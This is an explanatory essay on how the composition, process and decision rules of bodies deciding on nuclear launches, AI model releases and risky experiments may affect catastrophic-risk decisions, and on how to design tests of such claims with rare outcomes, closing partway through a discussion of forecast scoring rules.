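# How the Membership and Procedure of Decision Bodies Affect Catastrophic-Risk Decisions, and How to Test It

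## Who decides, how they decide, and why either might matter

Small groups make the decisions that could start or prevent a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the spread of a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, normally after conferring with advisers. Managers and directors of private companies decide whether to release new AI models. Expert panels advise governments on experiments with dangerous pathogens. Reformers often propose changing the membership or procedures of such groups because they believe this will lead to better decisions. That belief is plausible, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

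### Body, composition, process and decision rule

A *decision body* is the people who together make, or formally advise on, a decision. For an American nuclear launch, the body is the president and the officials who join an emergency conference when sensors detect a possible attack. The decision to release an AI model can involve several groups. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (its rules for models with dangerous capabilities), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership approved or rejected the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw those decisions. All three groups belonged to the decision body, although only the leadership could approve the recommendations.

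The person with formal authority over a decision is sometimes not the one who settled it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the order to bomb Hiroshima. When General Leslie Groves, director of the atomic bomb project, briefed President Harry Truman in April 1945, he assumed in his memorandum that the United States would use the bomb and that Japan was the target. The Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved the written order in July. Truman could have stopped the bombings, and he later insisted that the final decision had been his. But a researcher who recorded the decision body as "Truman and his advisers" would miss much of what happened.

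*Composition* means who belongs to the body, including their knowledge, backgrounds, interests, independence and dispositions (stable leanings, such as a readiness to use force). The launch conference would probably include the commander of Strategic Command (the military command responsible for nuclear forces), the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Any of them might be unreachable in an emergency, so the conference's composition depends partly on chance. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board committee would become independent, the committee had four members. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* lists a professor of machine learning, the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

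*Process* covers how the body gathers information, who speaks when, how it handles dissent and who has the final say. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that in a nuclear warning, officers first try to confirm what the sensors show, then bring in more senior people step by step, and add the president last. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably skip the steps and call the president at once. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews whether safeguards reduce severe risk enough and can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections.

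The *decision rule* is the part of the process that turns members' views into a decision, such as majority, unanimity or one leader's choice. In the United States, one leader decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, although officers must refuse an illegal one. OpenAI's rule was similar in form, since the advisory group could give its views but the leadership decided.

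The nuclear system does use votes, but they come after the launch order and give the voters no say in whether the order is wise. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and each crew "votes" to carry out the order by turning its keys. Two votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still fly if the other three crews (six officers) refused.

### Minutes, days, weeks and years

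The time available limits what a change of membership or procedure can do. The extreme case is deciding whether to launch on warning of attack. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Infrared satellites would detect the launch almost immediately, but the ground radars that confirm it might need some ten minutes to pick up the missiles. Some analysts estimate that detection, communication and the mechanics of launch would leave the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the system as "not designed to debate the decision".

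Those ten minutes apply only to retaliating before the attack lands. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that current policy also allows the president to "ride out" an attack and strike back with the surviving forces. Waiting gives the president time to find out whether the warning is false, but has terrible consequences if it is true. A president considering first use has no such deadline, and officers at the command centre could ask questions and convene advisers.

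A crisis usually lasts for days. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers spent most of a week comparing diplomacy, air strikes and a blockade of Cuba before Kennedy announced the blockade. In that time a leader can call in another expert, ask for a case against the favoured plan, or stop inviting a critic.

Decisions to release an AI model or go ahead with a risky experiment more often take weeks, and the body has some control over the date, so it can wait for more information. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, could ask for another round of evaluation, which nobody has time to do when deciding how to respond to incoming missiles.

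Standing American policy on the use of nuclear weapons develops over years. Each new president either keeps the existing guidance or issues new guidance. To draft new guidance, the National Security Council typically convenes a working group from the Defense, State and Energy departments and the Joint Staff. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs then add detail, planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers review the plans. This process produces the strike options in the "black book" that stays near the president at all times. The president may ask for an option that is not in the book, but in a crisis planners would have time to prepare only a fairly small new strike.

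People who never join the emergency conference have therefore decided most of what it will discuss. Similarly, an AI company's framework sets the thresholds for which models need extra safeguards long before any particular model is ready. Someone who wants to improve the ten-minute decision may do better to work on the body that spends a year writing the options. Evidence that a procedure helps that body does not show that it would also help the people making the ten-minute decision.

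### From the members to the outcome

Composition or process could affect outcomes through several steps. Members bring information and dispositions that affect what the group hears and how it discusses the problem. The discussion affects the decision, and the decision contributes to the outcome, which is whatever happens afterwards.

The political scientists Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, divide what advisers give a leader into information, analysis and recommendations. The paper's 2023 manuscript gives examples. In August 1964, President Johnson and his advisers needed information, and struggled for hours to establish whether North Vietnam had attacked an American destroyer a second time. Whether the Korean conflict of 1950 was a civil war or an act of communist aggression was a question of analysis, and the answer largely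 determined which recommendations made sense. Advisers also screen what reaches the leader, which was necessary by the mid-1960s, when American ambassadors were sending 400,000 words a day by telegraph. An adviser can therefore alter a decision without recommending anything, and a study that counted only recommendations would miss this influence.

Scholars disagree about whether advice depends more on the adviser's office or on the adviser as a person. An old maxim of bureaucratic politics holds that where officials stand depends on where they sit, so diplomats favour diplomacy and soldiers favour force. *Informing the Leader*, a study of American crises in the Cold War, proposes instead that an adviser's office shapes the information the adviser supplies. Jost and colleagues argue that the person matters more, and that a hawk (someone inclined to favour force) will give hawkish counsel in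 any office. If the office matters most, giving another department a seat should change the advice more than replacing the person in an existing seat, and the reverse should hold if the person matters most.

The chain also starts before the group meets, with appointments and invitations. Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of deliberations on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. When a leader who already favors escalation picks the participants, that preference may produce both a hawkish group and a hawkish decision, and the group may have contributed little to the decision.

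Luck and other actors affect the outcome both before and after a body decides. The information it receives may be wrong through no fault of its own. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting it, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. The military had detected no threat, so the president faced no launch decision, but the false warning might have been harder to dismiss during a confrontation. After the decision, an adversary makes its own choices, and nobody can recall a launched missile.

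For these reasons, *decision quality* should mean how well a decision used what could be known at the time, given the decider's aims, regardless of the outcome. A president might receive a missile warning that is 95% likely to be false, given all the available evidence, and decide to wait. The missiles would be real in one out of twenty such cases, but the decision would be equally good in all of them.

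### How individual traits might add up

Knowing every member's disposition is not enough to predict what the group will do. Political scientists call this the problem of aggregation, and Jost and colleagues sort the answers into three models.

According to the *emergence model*, members' traits do not predictably affect the group's decision. Its supporters hold this view for different reasons. Realists, who explain foreign policy by the balance of power, expect the pressures of the international system to push very different people towards the same choice. Some game theorists accept that traits might matter but think they combine in ways too complex to be worth studying. Others hold that a group has properties that cannot be reduced to those of its members.

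In the *leader model*, the leader's traits prevail. Leaders appoint many of their advisers and decide who attends. They can include a harmless dissenter to give the appearance of debate. They may also already hold firm beliefs and listen mainly to people who share them, in which case advisers seem influential only when they agree with the leader.

Jost and colleagues defend the *adviser model*, in which advisers' traits shape the result even though the leader makes the final decision. Foreign policy problems are hard and ill-defined, so leaders ask for advice, and that advice reflects the advisers' leanings. Jost and colleagues expect the model to fail where advisers fear punishment for disagreeing, where institutions keep them away from the leader, or where the leader is closed-minded. They regard the leader and adviser models as complementary, and they tested all three models on the records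 of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers.

Each model points to a different reform. If the emergence model is right, changing the members achieves little, but changing the procedure might still help. If the leader prevails, the result depends on who becomes leader and whether the rule requires anyone else's consent. If advisers shape the result, reform should focus on who is appointed and who is invited. The ten-minute case may be an exception, because there is hardly time for advice and advisers would have to influence the decision through the options written years earlier.

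However, none of the three models is about the quality of decisions. A more dovish group would do better when the warning is false but might do worse when an adversary yields only to pressure. It is easier to show that a group's composition changes its decisions than to show that it improves them.

### Majority votes and shared errors

The presidents and executives described above do not have to count votes. Voting is still the clearest setting in which to see when extra people ought to improve a decision. Take five members who must answer a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, such as whether a set of safeguards is adequate. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three members are:

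- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which members are right. The sum is 0.683, so the group is right about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single member. A group of nine such members would be right about 73% of the time, and a very large group would almost always be right. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

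This calculation depends heavily on the members' errors being independent. Suppose that half of all cases depend on one shared source of error, such as a briefing that every member has heard and nobody can check. In those cases all five members are right or wrong together, so the group does no better than one person. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.683, or about 64%, which halves the gain over a single member. A larger group with the same shared source of error could recover the loss, but it would need thirteen members to match five fully independent ones. Even with unlimited members it would reach only 80%, whereas the accuracy of an independent group would approach 100%.

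The American warning system compares data from infrared satellites and ground radars because the two rely on different physical principles. Five advisers who all depend on the same warning data add no further check on whether missiles are coming, though they may still disagree usefully about what to do.

The theorem also implies that adding members makes a group less accurate when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. This is a real possibility for catastrophic risks, where the situation may be new to everyone and experience may mislead.

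The decision rule changes which mistakes the group makes. If the same five members, each independently right 60% of the time, judged whether an experiment was safe, they would approve an unsafe experiment 32% of the time under majority rule. If approval needed all five votes, that figure would fall to 1% (0.4⁵), but the group would approve only 8% of safe experiments, compared with 68% under majority rule. Which rule is better depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

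The arithmetic does not account for members talking before they decide, as real members do. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) review experiments in which communication helped groups and others in which it hurt them. Discussion can uncover a better answer than any member had at the start. It can also lead to groupthink, in which a close-knit group reaches agreement by suppressing doubts its members would have raised on their own. Yang and Sandberg use the term more broadly, to mean that exchanging views can cause a group to lose independent information and perform worse as a result. Five advisers who arrive with separate judgements may all adopt the view of whoever spoke first, and their unanimous recommendation would then be worth little more than that one person's opinion.

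## Turning a general belief into a claim that can be tested

Some of the reasons reformers give are predictions that evidence could support or undermine, while others are partly about fairness. Anyone who wants to test a proposal has to separate these two kinds of reasons first.

### What advocates claim

In *The scientific case for diversity in nuclear weapons policymaking*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Reitmann argues that the American officials who control nuclear strategy are too alike, and that this may add to nuclear risk. Reitmann uses "diversity" to mean noticeable differences such as gender expression, skin colour, age and speech. People tend to assume that colleagues who look different also know different things and may disagree with them, so they check their own arguments more carefully and mention facts they would otherwise expect everyone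 to know. Groups of similar people are also more prone to groupthink, because members who challenge the consensus risk losing their place. Reitmann concludes that mixed teams misunderstand fewer tasks, make fewer errors and hear more new ideas.

Reitmann acknowledges much of the case against this argument. Many of the findings come from controlled experiments, and in a real office the same visible differences can split a team into camps that distrust each other. Members of mixed teams may also feel less sure of their decisions even when they are more accurate, which is a problem in nuclear policy because adversaries need clear and consistent signals. Reitmann interviewed eight people from the field, partly to see whether the experimental findings matched their experience. They knew that colleagues' backgrounds and opinions affected how they worked together, but generally noticed no effect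 of visible differences. Such an effect could exist unnoticed, but the interviews do little to support that part of the theory.

Reitmann and four co-authors also wrote a chapter on inclusion in BASIC's *De-siloing Existential Threats* (2023), an anthology by early-career nuclear specialists. They expect inclusion to widen the range of perspectives, correct old injustices, reduce harm, increase trust and help bring about disarmament. They warn, for example, that a mostly white workforce at a nuclear site might overlook a threat from white supremacists, because people are slow to see members of their own group as dangerous. They also object that nobody consulted Indigenous peoples during the negotiations for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, although nuclear testing had harmed their communities. Overlooking a threat is an error of judgement, whereas leaving out the people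 whom the tests harmed would be unfair even if consulting them had not changed the treaty.

The chapter relies on two popular articles for its claim that diverse teams make fewer mistakes. Reitmann's paper cites the same articles, so the chapter and the paper should not count as independent support for the claim.

A more basic objection is that new members may change nothing. Epstein (2026), in *The Absence Of Diverse And Divergent Voices In Policy Making*, notes that some feminist scholars have seen no shift towards disarmament as a result of women being in government. Newcomers may adapt to the group they join. When the scholar Carol Cohn attended a workshop on nuclear weapons in the 1980s, she ended up using the strategists' vocabulary despite trying not to. But Epstein also cites the campaigner Ray Acheson, who gives women and other under-represented groups much of the credit for the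 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a similar case about the study of human extinction. They object that a small group of scholars, with wealthy backers and unusual moral views, has too much influence over the field and the policies it recommends. They want a wider range of people in the field, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine its recommendations. They give three reasons:

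- The future of humanity is a communal project, so anyone who excludes a view needs a compelling argument for doing so.
- Diverse groups judge better. Here they rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used theory and computer simulations to argue that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a less varied group whose members are individually more accurate.
- Citizens act as a brake on dangerous policies, because they would suffer the consequences and are often more cautious than their governments.

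The second reason assumes that there is a right answer. If people disagree about which risks are worth taking, there may not be one, and Cremer and Kemp accept that a moral view can be unrepresentative without being wrong. As for the third reason, a brake can also stop useful things. Cremer and Kemp mention the common complaint that the public is too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power, but take it as evidence that ordinary people do worry about large risks.

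*Improving decision making in key institutions*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the broadest claim, that even small improvements in governments and powerful companies could matter greatly because these institutions have so much influence over catastrophic risks. But 80,000 Hours is less confident in this cause than in better-defined ones such as AI safety. "Improving decision making" is a "broad umbrella term" that covers forecasting, company governance and voting reform, among other things, and the people 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which matters most. Better emergency procedures might have shortened Americans' wait for reliable rapid COVID-19 tests, which was much longer than in similar countries, but a reformer would first have to find out which step caused the delay. 80,000 Hours also raises the objection that people worried about a particular problem,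 such as climate change, might achieve more by working on it directly than by trying to improve how institutions reason.

### Accuracy, values and legitimacy

These arguments mix three effects. A change in membership or procedure might make a body more *accurate*, so that it is right more often about factual questions such as whether a warning is false. It might change the body's *values*, the aims and priorities that members bring to a decision. Or it might make the decision more *legitimate*, so that the people it affects have better reason to accept it.

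Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War in 1945, changed a decision through his values when he removed Kyoto from the list of targets for the atomic bomb. Nagasaki took its place. His exact reason is uncertain, but Epstein notes that Stimson's memoirs point to Kyoto's importance for Japanese history, religion and art. Another secretary with the same facts might have left Kyoto on the list. Stimson's presence therefore affected which city the United States destroyed, but that is not evidence that he judged the facts better than someone else would have.

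A change in a panel's values can look like a gain in accuracy. Suppose that a panel reviews 100 proposed experiments, of which 20 are unsafe, and approves 52 safe ones and 8 unsafe ones. After its members change, it reviews a similar batch and approves only 3 unsafe experiments. If it still approves 52 safe ones, it has become better at telling safe from unsafe. But if it approves only 27 safe ones, the new members may just be more cautious, since they have rejected 25 more safe experiments to stop 5 more unsafe ones. That may be a good trade if an accident could start a pandemic, but it does not show better judgement. Similarly, the evidence that citizens are more cautious than governments suggests that citizens would approve fewer dangerous policies, but not that they can tell which policies are dangerous.

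Claims about legitimacy need different evidence from claims about the quality of decisions. A survey could show whether communities near a test site accept a decision more readily when their representatives took part in it. But their acceptance wouldn't show that the decision was good, because people may accept a bad decision if the procedure was fair, or reject a good one if officials made it in secret. A survey also can't settle who is entitled to a say, because that is a moral question.

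Acceptance can still affect risk, because officials have to carry out what a body decides. A former Pentagon official told Reitmann that some officials had questioned the value of including diverse colleagues in the Nuclear Posture Review (the US government's periodic review of its nuclear policy). They worried that traditionalists would not properly implement a review with "too much innovation". If they were right, a more diverse group could write a better policy that has less effect.

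Reitmann's argument shows how easy it is to confuse accuracy with values. Reitmann presents the scientific case as neutral about policy goals, so that supporters of both deterrence and disarmament can accept it. Yet one of the paper's main examples of the harm done by like-minded officials is that several nuclear-armed states refuse to consider a no-first-use policy (a promise never to use nuclear weapons first). This refusal is a mistake only if such a promise would be better, which many traditionalists deny. The dispute is partly factual, because the two sides disagree about whether the promise would invite a conventional attack. A body could judge that question more accurately and still decide to keep the option of striking first.

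### The same decision under two arrangements

A change improved a decision if the decision was better than the one the body would have made without the change, with everything else the same. If Y₁ is the quality of the decision with the change and Y₀ is its quality without it, the effect of the change is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both, because the body makes each decision only once.

This is why single cases prove little. In 2011 President Obama ordered air strikes on Libya with the advice of Hillary Clinton, Samantha Power and Susan Rice. Epstein takes this to confirm that under-represented voices do not necessarily change the outcome. But nobody knows what Obama would have done with other advisers. If he would have held back without them, the three women changed the outcome a great deal, though not in the direction advocates of disarmament would want.

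The same problem affects cases that favour diversity. NATO's 2022 policy on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats was the first version to consider gender, for instance in the protective equipment that men and women need. Reitmann, who was told about the policy by a senior NATO official, credits the diversity of the headquarters staff. That is plausible, but a less diverse staff might have made the same change if governments were asking for it.

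A study can get around the problem by comparing the average quality of many decisions under each arrangement, as long as the two sets of bodies were alike at the start. The surest way to make them alike is to assign people to groups at random, so that differences in ability or case difficulty tend to even out.

Without random assignment, a confounder can produce a misleading result. In 2015 the consultancy McKinsey reported that companies with more diverse leaders made higher profits, and advocates in many fields adopted the finding as the "business case" for diversity. According to Reitmann, the relationship disappeared once analysts adjusted for other variables, such as company size. Large companies might have both more diverse boards and higher profits without the boards causing the profits.

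### Which change?

"More diversity" is too vague a recommendation to guide appointments. Laura Holgate, a former Pentagon official, told Reitmann that colleagues had sometimes undermined her, but she could not say whether this was because she was the only woman in the room, a civilian among officers, or a political appointee. A researcher who compared meetings with and without her would also struggle to separate these explanations.

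Advocates of diversity mean different things by the word. Reitmann writes mainly about visible differences, whereas Cremer and Kemp want people who think differently. Visible differences may not bring different thinking, especially where a profession admits only people who have learned to think like its members. Michèle Flournoy, a former Under Secretary of Defense, recalled that in nuclear policy "You had to master the technical details before you could have an opinion." A group that recruits men and women with the same training and career may look more varied without gaining much new knowledge, while it might learn a lot from adding an arms-control specialist who looks like everyone else.

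It also matters whether the new person joins the group or replaces someone. Adding a sixth adviser to a group of five changes both its make-up and its size, and the jury theorem shows that size alone can affect accuracy. A fair comparison would give the other group a sixth member too, with a background like those of the existing five.

### When composition works through process

Researchers often adjust for other differences between groups, as the analysts did with company size. This is sensible for differences that were fixed before the membership changed, but it is a mistake for those that the new members cause, such as livelier discussion.

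Suppose that groups get a question right 80% of the time when somebody challenges the main assumption, and 60% of the time when nobody does. Somebody raises a challenge in 30% of uniform groups and 60% of mixed ones. The overall accuracy is:

- uniform groups: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%
- mixed groups: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%

Mixing the members has raised accuracy by six percentage points. But a researcher who "controls for process" by comparing mixed and unmixed groups separately, with and without a challenge, will find that both kinds of group are 80% accurate with a challenge and 60% accurate without one. The researcher would conclude that composition has no effect, when it works entirely through the challenges.

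The adjustment can even make a helpful change look harmful. When members of a uniform group challenge one another, the reason may be a good chair, who probably improves the group's decisions in other ways too. Comparing only the groups in which somebody spoke up would then mean comparing ordinary mixed groups with uniform groups that have unusually good chairs.

Some claims are about a combination of composition and process. Reitmann calls diversity "necessary but not sufficient", because leaders must also change how the team works. A test needs both uniform and mixed groups under the usual procedure and under an improved one. If Reitmann is right, only the mixed groups with the improved procedure should do clearly better. The researcher has to specify the improved procedure in advance, since otherwise an advocate could blame any disappointing result on poor leadership.

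### A worked example: diversity in nuclear policy

"More diverse nuclear policy bodies would reduce risk" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies a population, a change, a comparison, an outcome, a period and a mechanism. Here is one version, using Reitmann's theory:

*When six-person groups of American nuclear officials spend three months reviewing draft strike options, groups of three women and three men will judge more of the plan's assumptions correctly than groups of six men with similar experience, because their members will share more of what only they know.*

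The *population* is officials who spend months writing or reviewing nuclear options. The claim does not cover the president's emergency conference, which has only minutes to decide. Reitmann expects secrecy to rule out comprehensive studies of serving officials, so a researcher would probably have to recruit retired ones and give them a fictional plan. How well the result applies to real working groups would then be a separate question.

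The *change* is in one visible characteristic, gender. The researcher would match the groups on seniority, technical knowledge and home department, and train every chair in the same procedure. Otherwise the mixed groups might do better just because they had more people from the State Department or a better chair.

The main comparison is with groups of six men, but groups of six women would be a useful addition. Reitmann's theory is about the effect of mixing people, so it predicts that six women would do no better than six men. If the women's groups did as well as the mixed groups, something other than the mixture would have to explain the result.

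The *outcome* could be how accurately each group judges a plan's assumptions, since nobody can measure nuclear risk itself in an exercise. The researcher could write a plan that rests on twenty assumptions, make five of them false, and divide the evidence among the members' briefing folders. Each group would say which assumptions hold and score one point for each correct judgment, so a group that rejected all twenty would score only five. Groups would earn no points for recommending fewer weapons or a no-first-use policy, because that would reward particular values. The researcher could record those recommendations separately and ask other officials whether they would willingly carry out each group's plan.

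The *period* matters because mixed teams may have friction at first, which good leadership can reduce and bad leadership can make worse. A one-afternoon test could miss both the improvement and the damage. Scoring the groups at the end of the three months would give either time to appear.

The *mechanism* is that members of mixed groups share more information. The researcher could check this by recording the meetings and counting how many facts found in only one folder come up. If mixed groups score higher without sharing more, they are more accurate, but Reitmann's explanation is wrong. If they share more but score no higher, the theory is right that they share more but wrong that this makes them more accurate.

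A complete claim would also state how large an improvement would justify the change. Even a clear success would apply only to gender, and would provide little evidence about race, age or professional background. To claim that better-reviewed options lower nuclear risk, an advocate would still have to show that those options lead leaders to choose differently in a crisis.

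## Choosing what to measure when catastrophes are rare

Researchers cannot test a reform directly by counting the nuclear wars or engineered pandemics that happen with and without it, because there are too few decision bodies and too few such catastrophes. They have to measure something more common, and every available substitute can mislead.

### Counting catastrophes

Suppose each body has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a reform would cut this to 0.5%. The researcher follows two sets of bodies, or *arms*, one with the reform and one without, and counts body-years (one body observed for one year). By convention, the researcher needs enough body-years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the reform halves the risk, which is the study's *statistical power*, with only a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if the reform does nothing.

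The usual formula for each arm is:

body-years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the two variances) ÷ (difference in risk)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false findings and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The variance measures how much luck affects a yes-or-no event. It equals the probability that the event happens times the probability that it doesn't. With these risks:

- variance without the reform: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
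- variance with the reform: 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975
- sum of the variances divided by the squared difference: 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025 = 595
- body-years in each arm: 7.84 × 595 = about 4,700

In that many years the researcher should expect about 47 catastrophes without the reform and half as many with it. In a much smaller study, luck could easily create or hide such a difference.

The historical record is far too short to supply this much data. By 2026 the United States had had nuclear weapons for 81 years, Russia (including the Soviet Union) for 77, Britain for 74, France for 66, China for 62, Israel for roughly 59, India for 52, Pakistan for 28 and North Korea for 20. That adds up to a little over 500 state-years, about a ninth of what one arm of an experiment requires. Even an experiment that enrolled all nine states would take more than 1,000 years.

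Even this is optimistic. A nuclear war would probably involve at least two of the states, so their years are not independent. And if the annual risk per state is really 0.1%, detecting a fall to 0.05% would take about 47,000 state-years in each arm.

### What quiet years can show

Supporters of a reform may point out that nothing terrible has happened since a body adopted it. Suppose that twenty years have passed without a catastrophe. The chance of this is:

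- if the risk is still 1% a year: 0.99²⁰ = 0.818
- if the reform halved it to 0.5%: 0.995²⁰ = 0.905

Twenty quiet years are about 1.1 times as likely (0.905 ÷ 0.818) if the reform halved the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% than if it changed nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that the risk was halved at about 52.5%. It would take about 457 quiet years for the evidence to favor the halved risk by 10 to 1. Even if the reform had doubled the risk to 2%, there would be a 67% chance of twenty quiet years.

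A single catastrophe would also be weak evidence about whether the risk had fallen. A catastrophe is twice as likely in a given year at a 1% risk as at 0.5%, so one would favour the unchanged 1% risk by only 2 to 1.

Scholars of war face this problem with the "long peace", the decades since 1945 without a war between the great powers. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) describes simulations of future wars with a constant underlying rate. The post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. Even if there were no large wars at all, this would take only a few decades less. The record is too short to establish that the world has become more peaceful, though it may well have.

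Counting deaths instead of wars does not help. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites evidence that deaths vary so much from war to war that their theoretical average may be infinite. A single war could then outweigh every earlier one, and the average from a few peaceful decades would be a poor guide to future deaths.

### Only survivors can study the record

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on the historical record will therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur.

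Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of a low risk. Suppose that a giant volcano erupts in half of all generations, and that nine in ten eruptions kill everyone. Survivors looking back would find eruptions in only about one generation in eleven, far below the true rate. But only about one such world in 156,000 would last twenty generations, whereas almost one in five would last that long if eruptions really happened in one generation in eleven. People alive after twenty generations therefore have strong reason to believe in the lower rate. Thomas shows that this evidence from survival cancels out the undercounting of eruptions, so a long record points to a rate close to the one that survivors observe.

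This is a good reply about the overall risk, but it does not help a researcher compare two arms. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, any researcher alive to do the study will find no catastrophes in either arm, whichever arm was more dangerous.

Smaller catastrophes can cause ordinary survivorship bias. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet, because he would have found only living people whatever they ate. If he had chosen them at random when they were young, their survival would have been good evidence. Similarly, a researcher who surveys today's laboratories will miss any that closed after an accident. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing the laboratories at the start and then following all of them.

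### Five substitutes

The table compares five things that a researcher could measure instead.

| Measure | What it captures | How it misleads | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor events | How often something goes wrong that could have led to a catastrophe | Harmless events become rarer while dangerous ones do not, or staff change what they report | Minor reports fall but serious ones do not, or automatic logs contradict the reports |
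| Forecast accuracy | Whether members' beliefs about the future are correct | Forecasters pick easy questions, or are good only at predicting common events | The advantage disappears when everyone answers the same questions |
| Expert ratings | How well the body used its information, including things that are hard to count | Raters favour decisions that turned out well | Raters judge the same decision differently after reading a different ending |
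| Process checklists | Whether the body took steps that ought to help | Members go through the motions | Scores rise but members find no more errors and never change a plan |
| Planted errors | Whether the body finds mistakes that the researcher put there | Members become suspicious of everything, or the planted errors are easier than real ones | The body also rejects sound material, or misses real errors that outsiders find |

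### Precursor events

A precursor event is a near miss or lesser failure that could have led to a catastrophe, such as a false missile warning or an infection in a laboratory worker. Suppose a body has ten precursor events a year and a reform cuts this to five. For a count of independent events, the variance equals the average, so the same formula gives 7.84 × (10 + 5) ÷ 5² = 4.7. The researcher therefore needs to observe one body in each arm for about five years, or five bodies in each arm for one year. This is a thousandth of the time needed when counting catastrophes, because precursor events are a thousand times more common.

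Real events often come in clusters. One faulty component may set off three false warnings in a week, which makes the yearly count more variable. If the variance of that count were twice its average, the study would take more than nine years.

The bigger problem is that fewer precursors may not mean fewer catastrophes. If ten precursors occur a year and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 1%, and halving the number of precursors halves the risk. But suppose nine of them are harmless computer faults and the tenth, a false warning during a confrontation, has a 1% chance of starting a war. A reform that prevented five of the computer faults would halve the count without changing the risk. A researcher can reduce this problem by sorting events by seriousness before seeing the results, but there are fewer serious events, so the study takes longer.

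A reform can also change what happens in the events that still occur. For example, if officers see half as many false warnings but are twice as likely to believe each one, the danger has not fallen.

Changes in reporting can hide a real improvement or create a false one. Suppose ten events happen each year and staff report half of them. A new chair then halves the number of events and persuades staff to report them all. The record shows five events a year both before and after, so the reform appears to have failed. If staff had reported everything and a stricter chair frightened them into hiding half of it, the reform would appear to have succeeded. People can hide a minor fault more easily than a public failure like Hawaii's false warning of 2018, so a fall only in reports of minor faults is suspicious. Sensors that record events automatically provide a better check.

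The researcher also has to check whether the decision body had any influence over the events. An employee in a state agency caused the Hawaii alarm, so the alarm is not evidence of how good or bad the president's advisers are. Accidents in experiments that a committee approved would be more relevant to judging that committee.

### Forecast accuracy and the Brier score

A body that misunderstands its situation will probably make poor decisions, so a researcher can test how accurately its members forecast events. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared error of a probability forecast. Somebody who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The researcher averages the scores over many questions. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

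Some researchers add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a version of this method. Its worst possible score is 2, and a person who knows nothing and gives each of two answers a 50% chance scores 0.5.

If the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average Brier score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The second term comes from chance and doesn't depend on the forecast. The first term is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

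The trouble with rare events is that the first part becomes tiny. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the average scores are:

- forecast of 0.1%: 0.000999
- forecast of 0%: 0.001000
- forecast of 1%: 0.001080

If a catastrophe has a true chance of 0.1%, a forecaster who calls it impossible has an average Brier score only 0.000001 worse than one who forecasts the true chance, and better than one who says 1%. For an event with a true chance of 50%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.04 worse on average, which is 40,000 times as large a penalty.

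Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this reason enough to abandon the measure. In one example, an event happens 10% of the time, and a forecast of zero, which Jewson calls "a disaster", scores better than a forecast of 25%. He would instead score forecasts by their *likelihood*, the probability they gave to what happened. A forecast of zero would get the worst possible score once the event occurs.

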